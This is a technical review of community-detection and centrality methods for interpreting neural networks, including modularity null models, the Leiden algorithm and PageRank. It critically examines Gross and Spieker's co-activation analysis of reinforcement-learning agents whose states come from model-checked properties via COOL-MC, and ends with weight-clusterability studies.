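To measure how much two runs agree, or whether an agent's communities change between two sets of states, a researcher needs a measure of similarity between partitions. A raw percentage of overlap is easy to understand: it is the share of nodes that fall in matching communities once the communities of the two partitions have been paired up. But two unrelated partitions can have a high overlap by chance, especially if one community contains most of the nodes.

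The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this. It counts pairs of nodes, so it doesn't require matching communities at all:

ARI = (S − E) / [(P₁ + P₂)/2 − E], with E = P₁P₂/T

S is the number of pairs grouped together in both partitions, P₁ and P₂ are the numbers grouped together in the first and in the second, and T is the total number of pairs. E is the value of S expected by chance if the community sizes stay fixed. Identical partitions score 1, unrelated ones score about 0, and partitions that agree less than expected by chance score below 0.

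Suppose one run finds the two triangles, and another puts nodes 1 and 2 in one community and the other four nodes in a second. Five of the six nodes match, an overlap of 83%. The first partition groups 6 pairs of nodes together, the second groups 7, and 4 pairs are together in both. There are 15 pairs in total, so E is (6 × 7)/15 = 2.8 and the ARI is (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8) ≈ 0.32.

The gap can be much larger. Two partitions of 100 neurons could each have a community of 95 and a community of 5, with no neurons shared between the two small communities. The overlap would be 90%, but the ARI would be −0.05, because the partitions separate completely different neurons from the rest. Gross and Spieker report overlaps of 93% to 97% between communities in different sets of states, without correcting for chance. Those figures could reflect strong agreement or just one very large community.

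### Communities that are too large or badly connected

Modularity can also miss small communities. The standard example is a ring of 30 cliques. Each clique has five nodes, all connected to each other, and a single edge joins it to the next clique. The obvious partition treats each clique as a community. Fortunato and Barthélemy calculate that this partition scores 0.876, but merging neighbouring cliques into 15 pairs scores higher, at 0.888.

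The null model causes this. The degrees in each clique add up to 22 and those in the whole graph to 660, so the expected number of edges between two cliques is 22 × 22/660 ≈ 0.73. The actual number is 1, which is higher, so merging the cliques raises Q. As a graph grows, the expected number shrinks, so a single edge is enough to merge larger groups. This effect, called the resolution limit, applies in the simplest case to communities with fewer than about √(L/2) internal edges, where L is again the number of edges in the graph.

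The first round of the Louvain algorithm finds the 30 cliques, but the second merges them, so Blondel and colleagues suggest examining the intermediate partitions too. Another common remedy is to multiply the null model by a resolution parameter γ, where values above 1 give smaller communities and values below 1 give larger ones. But *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011) showed that when communities differ widely in size, a low γ merges the small ones and a high γ splits the large ones, and sometimes no value avoids both errors.

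The Constant Potts Model replaces the null model with a constant. Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, proposed it. In its simplest form, the score to maximise is

Σ [e − γn(n − 1)/2]

where the sum is over communities, e is the edge weight inside a community and n is its number of nodes. Two groups stay separate if the average weight between them, counting missing edges as zero, is below γ. In the ring of cliques, one of the 25 possible edges between neighbours exists, so the cliques stay apart if γ is above 0.04, however long the ring is. The two triangles are the best partition for any γ between 1/9 and 1.

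This model suits co-activation graphs because γ is a correlation. If γ is 0.3, two groups stay apart when the average correlation between them is below 0.3. The researcher still has to choose γ. Lancichinetti and Fortunato also suspect that every method that optimises one score for the whole graph has trouble with communities of very different sizes. The sensible approach is to try a range of values and look for communities that persist.

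Not every graph has a resolution limit. Good and colleagues took a ring of cliques and spread the same total inter-clique weight evenly over all pairs of cliques. In that graph, merging two cliques never raises Q. A co-activation graph that keeps all its edges, as in Soligo and colleagues' work, may be closer to this case than to the original ring, while a high threshold makes the graph sparse and brings back the resolution limit.

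Louvain can also produce disconnected communities, a flaw unrelated to the null model. Suppose one node is the only bridge between two halves of a community. If the algorithm moves that node to another community, the halves are no longer connected within their own, but moving any one of the remaining nodes may still lower the quality score that Louvain maximizes. The algorithm then merges the disconnected community into a single node and can no longer split it. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found that up to 25% of Louvain's communities were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected.

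Their Leiden algorithm adds a step before communities become single nodes. It splits each community into individual nodes and merges them again, but only within that community and only if they are well connected to it. Parts that don't belong together remain separate nodes in the smaller graph, so they can join different communities later. Traag and colleagues proved that every resulting community is connected, and their algorithm is also faster than Louvain, so there is little reason to prefer Louvain now. Like Louvain, Leiden makes random choices and needs repeated runs, and it has the same resolution limit when it maximises modularity.

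### Random graphs also have communities

Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, showed that a random graph can have a high modularity score even though it has no real groups. In a graph of 200 nodes where each pair has a 2% chance of an edge, a random split into seven groups puts about 8 edges inside each group. But there are so many possible splits that one of them typically puts about 36 edges inside each group, and a good algorithm will find something close to it. The resulting score is about 0.5, the same as for two perfectly separate groups. Fortunato and Barthélemy mention a common rule of thumb that a score above 0.3 or 0.4 indicates real modules, but this random graph exceeds both thresholds.

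The remedy is to maximise Q on many randomised versions of the data and check whether the real score is clearly higher. The result depends heavily on what is randomised. Guimerà and colleagues' approximate formula gives a score of only about 0.08 for a random graph with as many nodes and edges as Horta and colleagues' graph of MobileNetV2. The untrained copy of that network scored 0.22, so even random weights would look highly organised by this baseline.

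For an agent, a researcher could shuffle each neuron's activations across the states separately. This preserves the number of states and the range of each neuron's activations but destroys any relationship between neurons, so it shows how high a score chance can produce. Comparing the network with untrained copies shows how much of the structure comes from learning. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared 249 trained digit classifiers with 500 untrained ones.

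Lange and colleagues also found that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, raised Q more than the other techniques they tried. They had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. They attribute the increase to dropout training neurons to act as near-copies of each other, so that one can stand in for another. These copies form tight clusters, which raise Q but have little to do with dividing a task into parts.

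### Null models for correlations

The standard null model assumes that edges have non-negative weights and can be rearranged freely. But correlations can be negative, and they constrain each other, since two neurons that correlate strongly with a third must also correlate with each other. *Mesoscopic Structure of the Stock Market and Portfolio Optimization* (2021) also objects that one can't randomise the entries of a correlation matrix as if they were independent.

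Negative edges can make the null model produce impossible values, as the earlier worked example with neurons A, B, C and D shows. D's Pearson correlations add up to −1.52, C's to 1.03, and those of all four neurons to 0.81. The null model's expected correlation between C and D is therefore 1.03 × (−1.52)/0.81 ≈ −1.9. No correlation can be below −1, so any Q computed from such numbers is meaningless.

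Keeping only positive correlations or taking absolute values avoids impossible expected values of this kind, but the standard formula is biased even without negative correlations. In *Community detection for correlation matrices*, MacMahon and Garlaschelli (2013) proved that for a full correlation matrix, kᵢkⱼ/2m equals neuron i's correlation with the sum of all the neurons' activations, each rescaled to the same spread, times neuron j's correlation with that sum. If the neurons were independent, the expected correlation between two of them should be 0.

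Suppose a network has eight neurons that correlate perfectly with each other, another two that do the same, and no correlation between the groups. The standard null model gives these values:

| Pair of neurons | Actual correlation | Expected under the standard null model |
|---|---|---|
| both in the group of eight | 1 | 0.94 |
| both in the group of two | 1 | 0.06 |
| one in each group | 0 | 0.24 |

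The pairs in the larger group are perfectly correlated, but they barely exceed their expected value. MacMahon and Garlaschelli conclude that the largest community is the hardest to detect and that a resolution parameter doesn't remove the bias.

They propose three other null models. The first sets the expected correlation between any two different neurons to 0. This gives the same best partition as the Constant Potts Model with γ = 0, and it can handle negative correlations. But Masuda and colleagues note that it puts every neuron in one community if all the correlations are positive.

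The second null model allows for noise in a finite sample. Any correlation matrix is a sum of separate patterns of joint variation, each with a strength called its eigenvalue. If N neurons are unrelated and are recorded over T independent states, nearly all the eigenvalues lie between (1 − √(N/T))² and (1 + √(N/T))² when N and T are large. With 64 neurons and 6,400 states, this range is 0.81 to 1.21. The null model includes every pattern with an eigenvalue up to the top of the range, so only stronger patterns can produce communities.

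The third method also removes the strongest pattern, on the assumption that it affects all the neurons. MacMahon and Garlaschelli developed this for stock prices. For 445 US stocks over 2,500 days, noise should produce no eigenvalue above about 2, but the largest was about 175 because most stocks rise and fall with the market. Removing a similar network-wide trend from an agent's activations could reveal smaller groups, but it could also discard a real function if the whole network doesn't share the strongest pattern.

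These corrections have drawbacks. The noise calculation requires more states than neurons, so Gross and Spieker's larger set of 206 states would support an analysis of about 200 neurons at most. Scores under the new null models also tend to be much lower than ordinary ones, and they are meaningful only when compared with each other. Stricter null models can also leave no significant communities. In *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018), none of five real data sets had significant community structure under the third null model.

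### PageRank and important neurons

On a weighted graph with N nodes, Gross and Spieker define the PageRank of node i as

PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ PR(j)/kⱼ

PR(i) is the long-run share of time that a random walker on the graph spends at node i. At each step, with probability d, usually 0.85, the walker follows an edge from its current node, choosing heavier edges more often. Otherwise, it jumps to a random node. This interpretation requires that no edge weight is negative, because the weights determine the probability of following each edge and probabilities can't be negative.

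Without the random jumps, d is 1 and the formula becomes PR(i) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ PR(j)/kⱼ. One solution is PR(j) = kⱼ/2m, each node's share of the total edge weight. Substituting it turns every term in the sum into Aᵢⱼ/2m, and since node i's edge weights add up to kᵢ, the sum is kᵢ/2m, which equals PR(i). If the graph is connected, this is the only solution whose scores add up to 1. On an undirected graph, PageRank without jumps is therefore proportional to the total weight of a node's edges.

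The jumps often change PageRank only slightly. In the two triangles, nodes 3 and 4 each have a PageRank of 0.214 without jumps and 0.208 with d = 0.85, while the other nodes go from 0.143 to 0.146. The jumps have a larger effect when the graph has nearly separate communities. If ten neurons form one clique and three form another, with no edges between them, each neuron in the larger clique has a total edge weight of 9 and each in the smaller one has 2, but with jumps all 13 have the same PageRank. So PageRank partly measures a neuron's importance relative to others in its own community. This might be why Horta and colleagues found that it identified important neurons more reliably than total edge weight.

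A high centrality rank mainly means that a neuron correlates with many others, which doesn't establish that it matters for the agent's action. In a Q-network, for example, a neuron that only tracks how good the situation is may correlate with most of the network and with every output without affecting which action the agent chooses. A hundred almost identical neurons would also all rank highly, even though disabling any one of them might make no difference. A neuron that is active only when the taxi should pick up a passenger could be essential but rank low because it has few strong correlations.

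Communities have the same weakness, because a co-activation graph can only group neurons by how similarly they respond to inputs. Lange and colleagues grouped neurons this way, and then again by how similarly they affected the output or the training loss, and found that the two kinds of grouping had little in common.

### What to ask about a reported score

If a paper reports a modularity of Q = 0.30 for a policy network, the first things to check are the null model and the score that shuffled activations or untrained networks get under the same procedure. The agent's communities are probably worth interpreting if these baselines score 0.05, but probably not if they score 0.25.

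A reader should also check how many times the researchers ran the algorithm and how well the partitions agreed, preferably measured by average ARI. Researchers can report a score from a single run, but they need agreement across several runs to claim that particular neurons belong together.

Finally, the paper should explain how negative correlations were handled. Dropping them, taking their absolute values, and using a null model that allows them can produce three different sets of communities from the same recording. Gross and Spieker don't describe how they handled negative values, and they also don't report a baseline score or the number of runs.

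## Analysing the states covered by a verified safety property

Horta and colleagues could interpret their graphs because every test image had a label. They could look for the neurons that respond to images labelled as sandals, for example. An agent's states have no such labels, and even a list of every state that a taxi agent can encounter doesn't show which ones belong together. Gross and Spieker see this lack of outside knowledge as the main obstacle to using co-activation graphs in reinforcement learning.

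Gross and Spieker get the missing knowledge from a model checker, a program that calculates exactly how likely a system is to reach certain states. The researcher writes a property of the trained agent, such as "the taxi eventually finishes two jobs", and the model checker verifies it. The states the agent can pass through on the way then become the data for a co-activation graph. They call the result a semi-global explanation, because it covers more than a single decision but less than the agent's whole behaviour.

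### From a policy to a Markov chain

This analysis uses COOL-MC, a tool that Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) introduced in a paper of the same name. COOL-MC needs a trained policy, a property, and a description of the environment as a Markov decision process, written in the PRISM modelling language. It uses Storm, a model checker for Markov chains and other probabilistic models, to do the verification.

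A Markov decision process leaves the choice of action open. Once a trained policy makes that choice in every state, the only uncertainty left is the randomness of the environment. The result is a Markov chain, which consists of a set of states and a fixed probability of moving from each state to each possible next one. Because this chain depends on the policy, researchers call it the induced Markov chain. COOL-MC builds it as follows:

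1. Start with the initial state.
2. Feed the state to the policy network and take the action it picks.
3. Use the PRISM model to find every state that this action can lead to, and record the probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new state until there are none left.

COOL-MC follows only the actions that the policy chooses, so the chain can be far smaller than the full model. For a taxi with ten units of fuel and two jobs to do, the full model has 8,576 states and 39,608 transitions. Under one policy that Gross and colleagues trained, the taxi could reach only 252 states, with 507 transitions.

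The reduction is not always this large. In a 10×10 grid with two moving obstacles, a trained policy could still reach 1,000,000 of the 1,077,628 states, although the number of transitions fell from 119 million to 29 million. That was enough for Storm to verify the chain on the same laptop where it had run out of memory on the full model. On a 12×12 grid, Storm failed on the chain too.

The method works only if the states and actions are discrete and the policy chooses each action from the current state alone. Someone also has to write the PRISM model. Storm's results are exact for that model, but COOL-MC does not check that the model matches the environment in which the agent was trained or will be used.

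### Writing the property

Researchers write the property in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for statements about the probability of events over time. Two of its expressions are enough for most of the properties here:

- ◊A, or "eventually A", means that the agent reaches a state of type A at some point.
- A U B, or "A until B", means that the agent stays in states of type A until it reaches a state of type B.

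A property adds a probability to such an expression. P≥0.8(◊A) means that the agent reaches A with a probability of at least 0.8, which is either true or false. For P=?(◊A), Storm computes the probability itself. A property can also include a time limit. For instance, Gross and colleagues found that one of their policies for running an electricity grid had a 2% chance of causing a blackout within 1,000 steps.

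*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) gives a four-state example small enough to verify by hand. A patient can receive one of two treatments. With the first, the patient survives with probability 0.3 and otherwise enters an intermediate state. With the second, the patient enters the intermediate state with probability 0.4 and otherwise dies. From the intermediate state, the patient survives with probability 0.8.

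A policy that picks the first treatment has a survival probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. A policy that picks the second has a survival probability of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Only the first policy therefore satisfies the property P≥0.8(◊survival). Storm does the same kind of calculation for chains with thousands of states. Unlike an estimate from test runs, its result includes paths that the agent takes only once in a million episodes.

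### Which states a property covers

COOL-MC leaves out states that cannot affect the property. If the property is that the taxi eventually finishes one job, nothing that happens after the first drop-off can change the answer, so the search can stop there. The property decides which states go into the co-activation graph. In *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of bridge maintenance, the chain for one trained policy had 27,856 states when the question was whether a bridge would ever fail, but only 5,174 when it was whether one would ever fall into poor condition. A bridge passes through poor condition long before it fails, so the second search stops earlier.

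Two properties of the same policy will often share many states, because every run starts from the same place. For example, nearly all the states for finishing one job should also be among the states for finishing two.

Gross and Spieker label these states in two ways. In the first, they label the whole set with the property itself and compare the resulting graph with the graph for another property. In the second, they sort the states of one property by a measure calculated for each state, separating critical states, where the choice of action has a large effect on the reward, from non-critical ones.

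They classify a state as critical if the policy network's highest Q-value exceeds its lowest by at least 100. This measure is easy to compute, but it can give odd results. Suppose the six actions have Q-values of −200, −202, −203, −205, −206 and −320. The difference is 120, so the state counts as critical, although the agent could take any of five actions and do about equally well. The difference between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions would show whether the agent has to take one particular action.

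### The taxi agent

The taxi has to pick up passengers and take them to their destinations before it runs out of fuel. Its six actions are moving in each of four directions, picking up a passenger and dropping one off. Its inputs include its own position, the passenger's location and destination, the fuel level, whether the passenger is on board and how many jobs it has completed. The first passenger's location and destination are fixed, and the environment draws those of later passengers at random from four places.

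The penalty for each step is 21 points plus the distance to the passenger or, once the passenger is on board, to the destination. A pick-up has a penalty of 21 points, and a successful drop-off has none. The trained policy had an average penalty of 615 points per episode.

Storm verified that this policy finishes one job with probability 1 and two jobs with probability 1. Gross and Spieker call these safety properties, which is a broad use of the term, since finishing jobs is the taxi's task. But they also imply something about safety in the usual sense. Because an episode ends when the fuel runs out, a taxi that is certain to finish two jobs is also certain not to run out of fuel first. The penalty alone would not establish this, because the published formula does not penalise running out of fuel, and running out ends the episode and therefore stops the penalties.

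For each set of states, Gross and Spieker built a co-activation graph, found communities with the Louvain algorithm and ranked the neurons by PageRank. The ranking includes the input nodes, so it also orders the inputs by importance.

| States | Number | Q | Community overlap | Layer of top neuron | Top-ranked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing one job | 12 | 0.29 | 97% with two jobs | 1 | fuel, destination (x), jobs completed |
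| Finishing two jobs | 206 | 0.25 | 97% with one job | 3 | destination, jobs completed |
| Critical | 22 | 0.25 | 93% with non-critical | 4 | destination, passenger on board |
| Non-critical | 184 | 0.23 | 93% with critical | 3 | destination, taxi's position (x) |

The critical and non-critical states are the same 206 states from the two-job property, split in two.

Gross and Spieker interpret the higher Q for the first job as a sign of stronger interactions among neurons, and they interpret the higher Q for critical states the same way. A simpler explanation is the number of states. In both comparisons the smaller set has the higher Q, and fewer states produce stronger chance correlations and fewer distinct patterns of activation. The researchers could have tested this for the first job by drawing 12 of the 206 states at random a few hundred times and computing Q for each draw. If many of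 the draws also reached 0.29, the number of states would be enough to explain the difference.

The comparison between critical and non-critical states has a further problem, because the labels come from the network's own outputs. In every critical state, the highest Q-value is at least 100 above the lowest. This constrains the relationship between those two values within the critical set, whatever the hidden neurons do. Some differences between the graphs could therefore come from how the states were sorted.

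### A puzzle about the first job

The inputs ranked highest for the first job are strange. During that job, the number of jobs completed is always 0 and the destination never changes. Correlation is undefined for a constant input, so neither should rank highly. Gross and Spieker say that the passenger's initial location is irrelevant to the first job because the starting location and destination are always the same. By that reasoning, the destination should be irrelevant too, but its x-coordinate is among the top three.

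The most likely explanation is that the 12 states include the moment just after the drop-off, when the count of completed jobs rises to 1 and a new passenger appears with a new destination. Both inputs would then change together at the very end, so they would correlate with every neuron that also changes then, which might be much of the network. If so, their high rank reflects the end of the job and is little help in explaining how the taxi drives to its first passenger.

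The 50 top-ranked hidden neurons also have similar importance scores, from about 0.8 to 1 in the plots that Gross and Spieker published. The plots show four layers with neuron numbers up to about 500, so there are probably around 2,000 hidden neurons in total. Because the top scores are so close, adding or removing a few states could easily change which neuron comes first. The finding that the top neuron is in layer 1 for one job and in layer 3 for two jobs should carry little weight unless it holds after such changes.

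### The cleaning robot

In the second environment, a robot cleans rooms. Its inputs are two kinds of dirt, its energy, how slippery the floor is, and whether the room is blocked. It has nine actions, including two ways of charging and several ways of cleaning. An episode ends if the robot runs out of energy, has a collision, or cleans a room that is already clean.

Gross and Spieker compared the states for two properties, that the robot runs out of energy with probability 0.6 and that it switches rooms wrongly with probability 0.02. Q is 0.37 for the first and 0.35 for the second. The communities overlap by 95%, and the ranking of the inputs is identical.

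A policy can have a verified safety property and still be unsafe. For example, Storm established that the robot runs out of energy in 60% of episodes. A researcher who reads that an analysis covers "safety-verified" states should check the property and its probability before assuming that the agent behaves well in them.

The identical ranking is not very encouraging, because if the graphs picked out what matters for each property, one would expect the energy level to matter more for running out of energy than for entering the wrong room. The robot may rely on the same inputs for both, but the two sets may also consist of mostly the same states, since both properties cover what the robot does from the start of an episode until something goes wrong. Gross and Spieker do not report how many states each set has or how many they share. They conclude that the method works similarly in other environments.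 The experiment shows that one can run the method on a second agent, but they did not test whether the robot's top-ranked inputs matter for its behaviour.

### Removing the top-ranked inputs

They did run such a test for the taxi, using a method from *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024). The researcher sets all the weights leaving an input node to zero, which has the same effect as always feeding the network a 0 for that input. COOL-MC then builds a new Markov chain for the altered policy, and Storm verifies the property again. The new chain is necessary because the altered policy may choose different actions and reach states that the original never did.

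| Property | Inputs removed | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing two jobs | destination, jobs completed | 1 | 0.25 |
| Finishing one job | fuel, destination (x), jobs completed | 1 | 0 |

Gross and Spieker conclude that their method correctly identifies the neurons that matter for each property. The results show that the policy depends on at least some of these inputs, and the probabilities are exact. The results also contain information that the paper does not use.

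To explain the result of 0.25 for two jobs, Gross and Spieker suggest that the taxi now picks one of the four possible destinations at random. But the policy is deterministic, so the randomness must come from the environment. A taxi without information about the destination could always drive the second passenger to the same place, which would be the right place for one passenger in four.

The same result helps identify which input mattered for the first job. The altered taxi finishes two jobs a quarter of the time, so it must finish its first job at least that often, even without the destination and the number of jobs completed. When Gross and Spieker also removed the fuel level but kept the destination's y-coordinate, the probability of finishing one job fell to zero. Removing the fuel level is therefore the most likely cause. The number of jobs completed almost certainly played no part.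 If the network receives the plain count, that input is already 0 throughout the first job, and removing it changes nothing.

Even the result for fuel is hard to interpret. A taxi that is still driving always has some fuel, because the episode ends when it runs out. Setting the input to 0 therefore gives the network a value it rarely or never had to act on in training, and a network can fail on unfamiliar values of an input even if that input plays little part in its normal decisions. A gentler test would set the fuel level to an ordinary value in every state. COOL-MC can already make this kind of change. In an earlier experiment, Gross and colleagues made a taxi policy treat every fuel level from 6 to 10 as 6 and verified the policy again.

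The largest gap in the test is that Gross and Spieker removed only top-ranked inputs. To show that the ranking is informative, they would also have to remove low-ranked inputs and find that the taxi does not fail. Their description of the taxi lists ten inputs. If removing any one of five of them would make the taxi fail, three inputs chosen at random would include at least one of those five 92% of the time, so a random ranking would usually pass the same test.

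Gross and Spieker came closest to this comparison in their 2024 work. They removed the x-coordinate of the passenger's location from another taxi policy, and it still finished two jobs with probability 1. They also removed the selling price from a stock-trading agent, which still avoided bankruptcy with certainty. But in a grid with moving obstacles, removing the agent's own x-coordinate cut the probability of avoiding a collision from 0.68 to 0.25. The test can therefore separate dispensable inputs from the others. However, nobody had ranked these inputs with a co-activation graph, so the results do not show whether PageRank would have placed the dispensable ones last.

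The co-activation graph may not be needed for analysing inputs. Gross and colleagues built the Markov chain of a taxi policy in about five seconds, and verification took almost no time. At that speed, a researcher could remove each of the ten inputs in turn and verify the property again in under a minute. The sepsis study by Gross ranks a policy's inputs this way, without a co-activation graph. Even disabling each of 2,048 hidden neurons in turn would take less than three hours. This would give an exact list of the neurons that the property depends on individually, and comparing it with the PageRank list would be a much stronger test than removing two or three inputs.

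The claims about layers need a similar test. Gross and Spieker found that the second hidden layer was the most relevant on average in both environments. They suggest that most of the decision is complete by then, and that the last layer mainly passes it on to the right action. PageRank cannot establish this because it measures correlation, not influence on the decision. When Gross and Spieker pruned different layers of a taxi policy in 2024, the damage did not consistently depend on the layer.

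In these tests, Gross and Spieker removed inputs that PageRank had ranked highly, but they did not disable a community of neurons that the Louvain algorithm had found. The communities may be modules, but the pruning results are not evidence for or against this.

### A complete set, but a small one

Twelve states is very few for a graph of about 2,000 neurons. The best defence of using so few is that they are all the states the property covers, so there is no sampling error and a significance test would be irrelevant.

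This reply works for descriptive claims. A researcher can state exactly how this policy's neurons behave together in every state it can reach up to its first drop-off, including rare ones that a recording might miss, which few interpretability methods allow.

Analysing the states covered by the property does not help with claims about what the neurons do. The first journey is always the same and the policy is deterministic, so the 12 states are probably little more than the steps of one route. On such a route, the fuel level falls as the distance to the next stop shrinks, so a neuron that tracks fuel will correlate strongly with one that tracks distance, although their functions differ.

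Completeness also depends on the policy. Retraining the taxi from a different random seed would produce a new network and probably a different set of reachable states. Gross and Spieker report results for one policy in each environment, and exact correlations for that policy are not evidence that a second one would have similar communities or the same top-ranked inputs.

Finally, a complete list counts every state once, however often the taxi visits it. The first job is part of every episode, but its 12 states make up at most 6% of the 206 states for finishing two jobs. The second job has more states because its passenger can have several locations and destinations, and the taxi meets only one combination per episode. The graph for two jobs therefore mostly describes the second job. Because the Markov chain contains the probability of every transition, a researcher could easily correct for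 this by calculating the expected number of visits to each state and weighting the correlations by these numbers. The result would describe typical behaviour and still be exact.

### What a 97% overlap can mean

Gross and Spieker conclude from the 97% overlap that the same regions of the network process both taxi properties. They do not define the overlap, so it could be high by chance if one community contains nearly every neuron. This possibility should be ruled out first.

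The modularity scores make this unlikely. If two communities have shares p and 1 − p of the total edge weight, their modularity Q is at most 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p), which it reaches when no edges run between them. For Q to reach 0.29, the larger community can have at most 82% of the edge weight, and for 0.25, at most 85%.

If the communities' shares of the neurons are about the same as their shares of the edge weight, two unrelated partitions would overlap by about 0.82 × 0.85 + 0.18 × 0.15, or 72%. The same calculation gives at most about 76% for critical and non-critical states and 64% for the cleaning robot. The reported figures of 97%, 93% and 95% are well above these, so the communities probably agree.

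This calculation assumes that no edge weight is negative. It also ignores neurons that are silent in both sets of states. These neurons could inflate the overlap without affecting Q. Gross and Spieker could settle this by reporting the adjusted Rand index for the active neurons only.

If the agreement is real, it weakens one objection to using small sets of states, that the communities could be coincidental. Communities that arose by coincidence over 12 states would be unlikely to appear again over 206 states, at least 194 of which are not among the 12.

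But agreement between communities does not show that the network uses the same neurons for both properties. Although every neuron in an ordinary feed-forward network computes an activation for every state, the neurons that influence the choice of action might differ between the properties. A co-activation graph does not measure this influence.

The communities could also be a fixed feature of the network that appears whatever states are used as input. Two neurons in the first hidden layer with nearly the same incoming weights will have nearly the same activation in any state, whether the taxi is on its first job, on its second, or in a situation it could never reach. If most of the communities consist of neurons like these, the communities found for any two properties will overlap strongly. Selecting states at random would then have produced much the same communities as selecting them with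 the model checker.

A researcher could test this by feeding the network states that the policy never reaches. In the 2022 version of the taxi, more than 8,000 of the 8,576 states are available for this test. If their communities also match those of the two-job property by 97%, the overlap has nothing to do with finishing jobs. If the match is much weaker, the communities depend on which states the agent visits, which makes the agreement between the one-job and two-job properties more interesting.

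An untrained network would be a useful second comparison. If its communities also overlapped by 97% between the two sets of states, the overlap would not be evidence of anything the taxi has learned. The untrained network would also provide a baseline for Q, which matters because the taxi's scores of 0.23 to 0.29 are close to the 0.22 of Horta and colleagues' untrained image classifier. Gross and Spieker report neither comparison.

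## Modules in the weights and modules in the activations

The taxi agent's communities may only reflect fixed features of its network, such as neurons with nearly the same incoming weights. To interpret these communities, it helps to know whether networks form modules without being trained to, and whether groups in the weights match groups in the activations. Nearly all the evidence on these questions comes from image classifiers, so it can only suggest what to expect from agents.

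### Cutting a weight graph into groups

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) uses only the weights. It turns trained classifiers into weight graphs, using the absolute value of each weight so that strong negative connections count as much as strong positive ones. In convolutional networks, each node is a whole channel.

They rated partitions by the normalised cut, or n-cut, which is low when the groups are well separated. Each group contributes the weight of the edges leaving it divided by the sum of its nodes' degrees, and the n-cut is the sum of these contributions. In the earlier graph of two triangles joined by one edge, each triangle has one edge leaving it and degrees that sum to 7, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.29.

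The n-cut divided by the number of groups, k, is the average share of a group's edge weight that leads out of the group. For the triangles, this share is 14%. If edges were placed without regard to the groups, the n-cut would be about k − 1. Unlike the modularity score, the n-cut has no built-in null model, and the researcher has to choose k.

No fast method is known for finding the partition with the lowest n-cut, so Filan and colleagues used an approximation called spectral clustering:

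1. Build the normalised Laplacian, a matrix with 1s on the diagonal. The entry for nodes i and j is minus the weight of their edge, divided by i's degree.
2. Compute the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each one assigns a number to every node, so every node ends up with k numbers.
3. Group nodes with similar numbers, using a standard algorithm called k-means.

This works because an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue assigns similar numbers to strongly connected nodes. For the two triangles, the first eigenvector assigns the same number to every node, and the second assigns 1, 1, 0.59, −0.59, −1 and −1 to nodes 1 to 6. Splitting the nodes by these numbers recovers the triangles.

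### Trained networks and their shuffled copies

A network with a few large weights and many small ones can have a low n-cut by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered every copy into 12 groups. The table shows how many trained networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffled copies. Pruning removed 90% of the weights. During training, the L1 penalty discourages large absolute weights and the L2 penalty large squared weights.

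| Network and images | Training | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits and clothing | no penalty | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| | dropout | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| | L1 penalty | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| | L2 penalty | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Small convolutional, digits and clothing | no penalty | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| | dropout | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| | L1 penalty | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
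| | L2 penalty | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Larger convolutional (VGG), CIFAR-10 | no penalty | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| | dropout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| | L1 penalty | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| | L2 penalty | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| | dropout and L2 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

They also tested six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies.

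Filan and colleagues' conclusion that clusterability is common is fair for fully connected networks, but their results for convolutional networks depend heavily on the training method. An agent that takes pixels as input usually has convolutional layers, so its weights may not form groups.

The differences are also small. In fully connected digit classifiers without a penalty or pruning, the average n-cut was 10.02, compared with 10.17 for the shuffled copies, meaning that about 83.5% of a group's edge weight led out of the group, compared with 84.7% after shuffling. Even in the VGG networks with dropout and pruning, where the gap was much larger, 53% led out, compared with 66% after shuffling.

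An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), reported similar results with four groups and 320 shuffled copies. Without dropout, seven of ten pruned digit classifiers and all ten clothing classifiers had a lower n-cut than every shuffled copy. Only one of ten CIFAR-10 classifiers did, and five had a higher n-cut than every copy. Despite its title, the paper describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". About half of the edge weight in the digit classifiers crossed between groups, so a network can differ reliably from its shuffled copies while being far from having separate parts.

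### Groups without sub-tasks

Filan and colleagues suspected that groups form because different parts of a network compute different things. Their own experiments give this idea mixed support.

In one experiment, networks were trained on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks couldn't learn the labels, and none of the 20 had a lower n-cut than every one of its shuffled copies. With 3,000 images and no dropout, all ten networks memorised the labels and had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffled copies. Their average n-cut was 8.75, against 9.15 for the copies. That gap is at least as large as the one for networks trained on real digits (8.88 against 9.18).

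So the groups come from learning, not from the training algorithm alone. But networks that memorised random labels, which have no meaningful sub-tasks, were as clusterable as real digit classifiers. Groups in an agent's weights are therefore weak evidence that the agent divides its task into parts.

Another experiment used pairs of digits side by side. Some networks had to add two different digits and give the last digit of the sum, which should favour processing the two halves separately. Others received two images of the same digit and had to identify it. After pruning, the n-cut was 0.72 below the shuffled average for the addition task, compared with 0.11 for the identification task. With pictures of clothing, the gaps were nearly equal, at 0.41 and 0.35.

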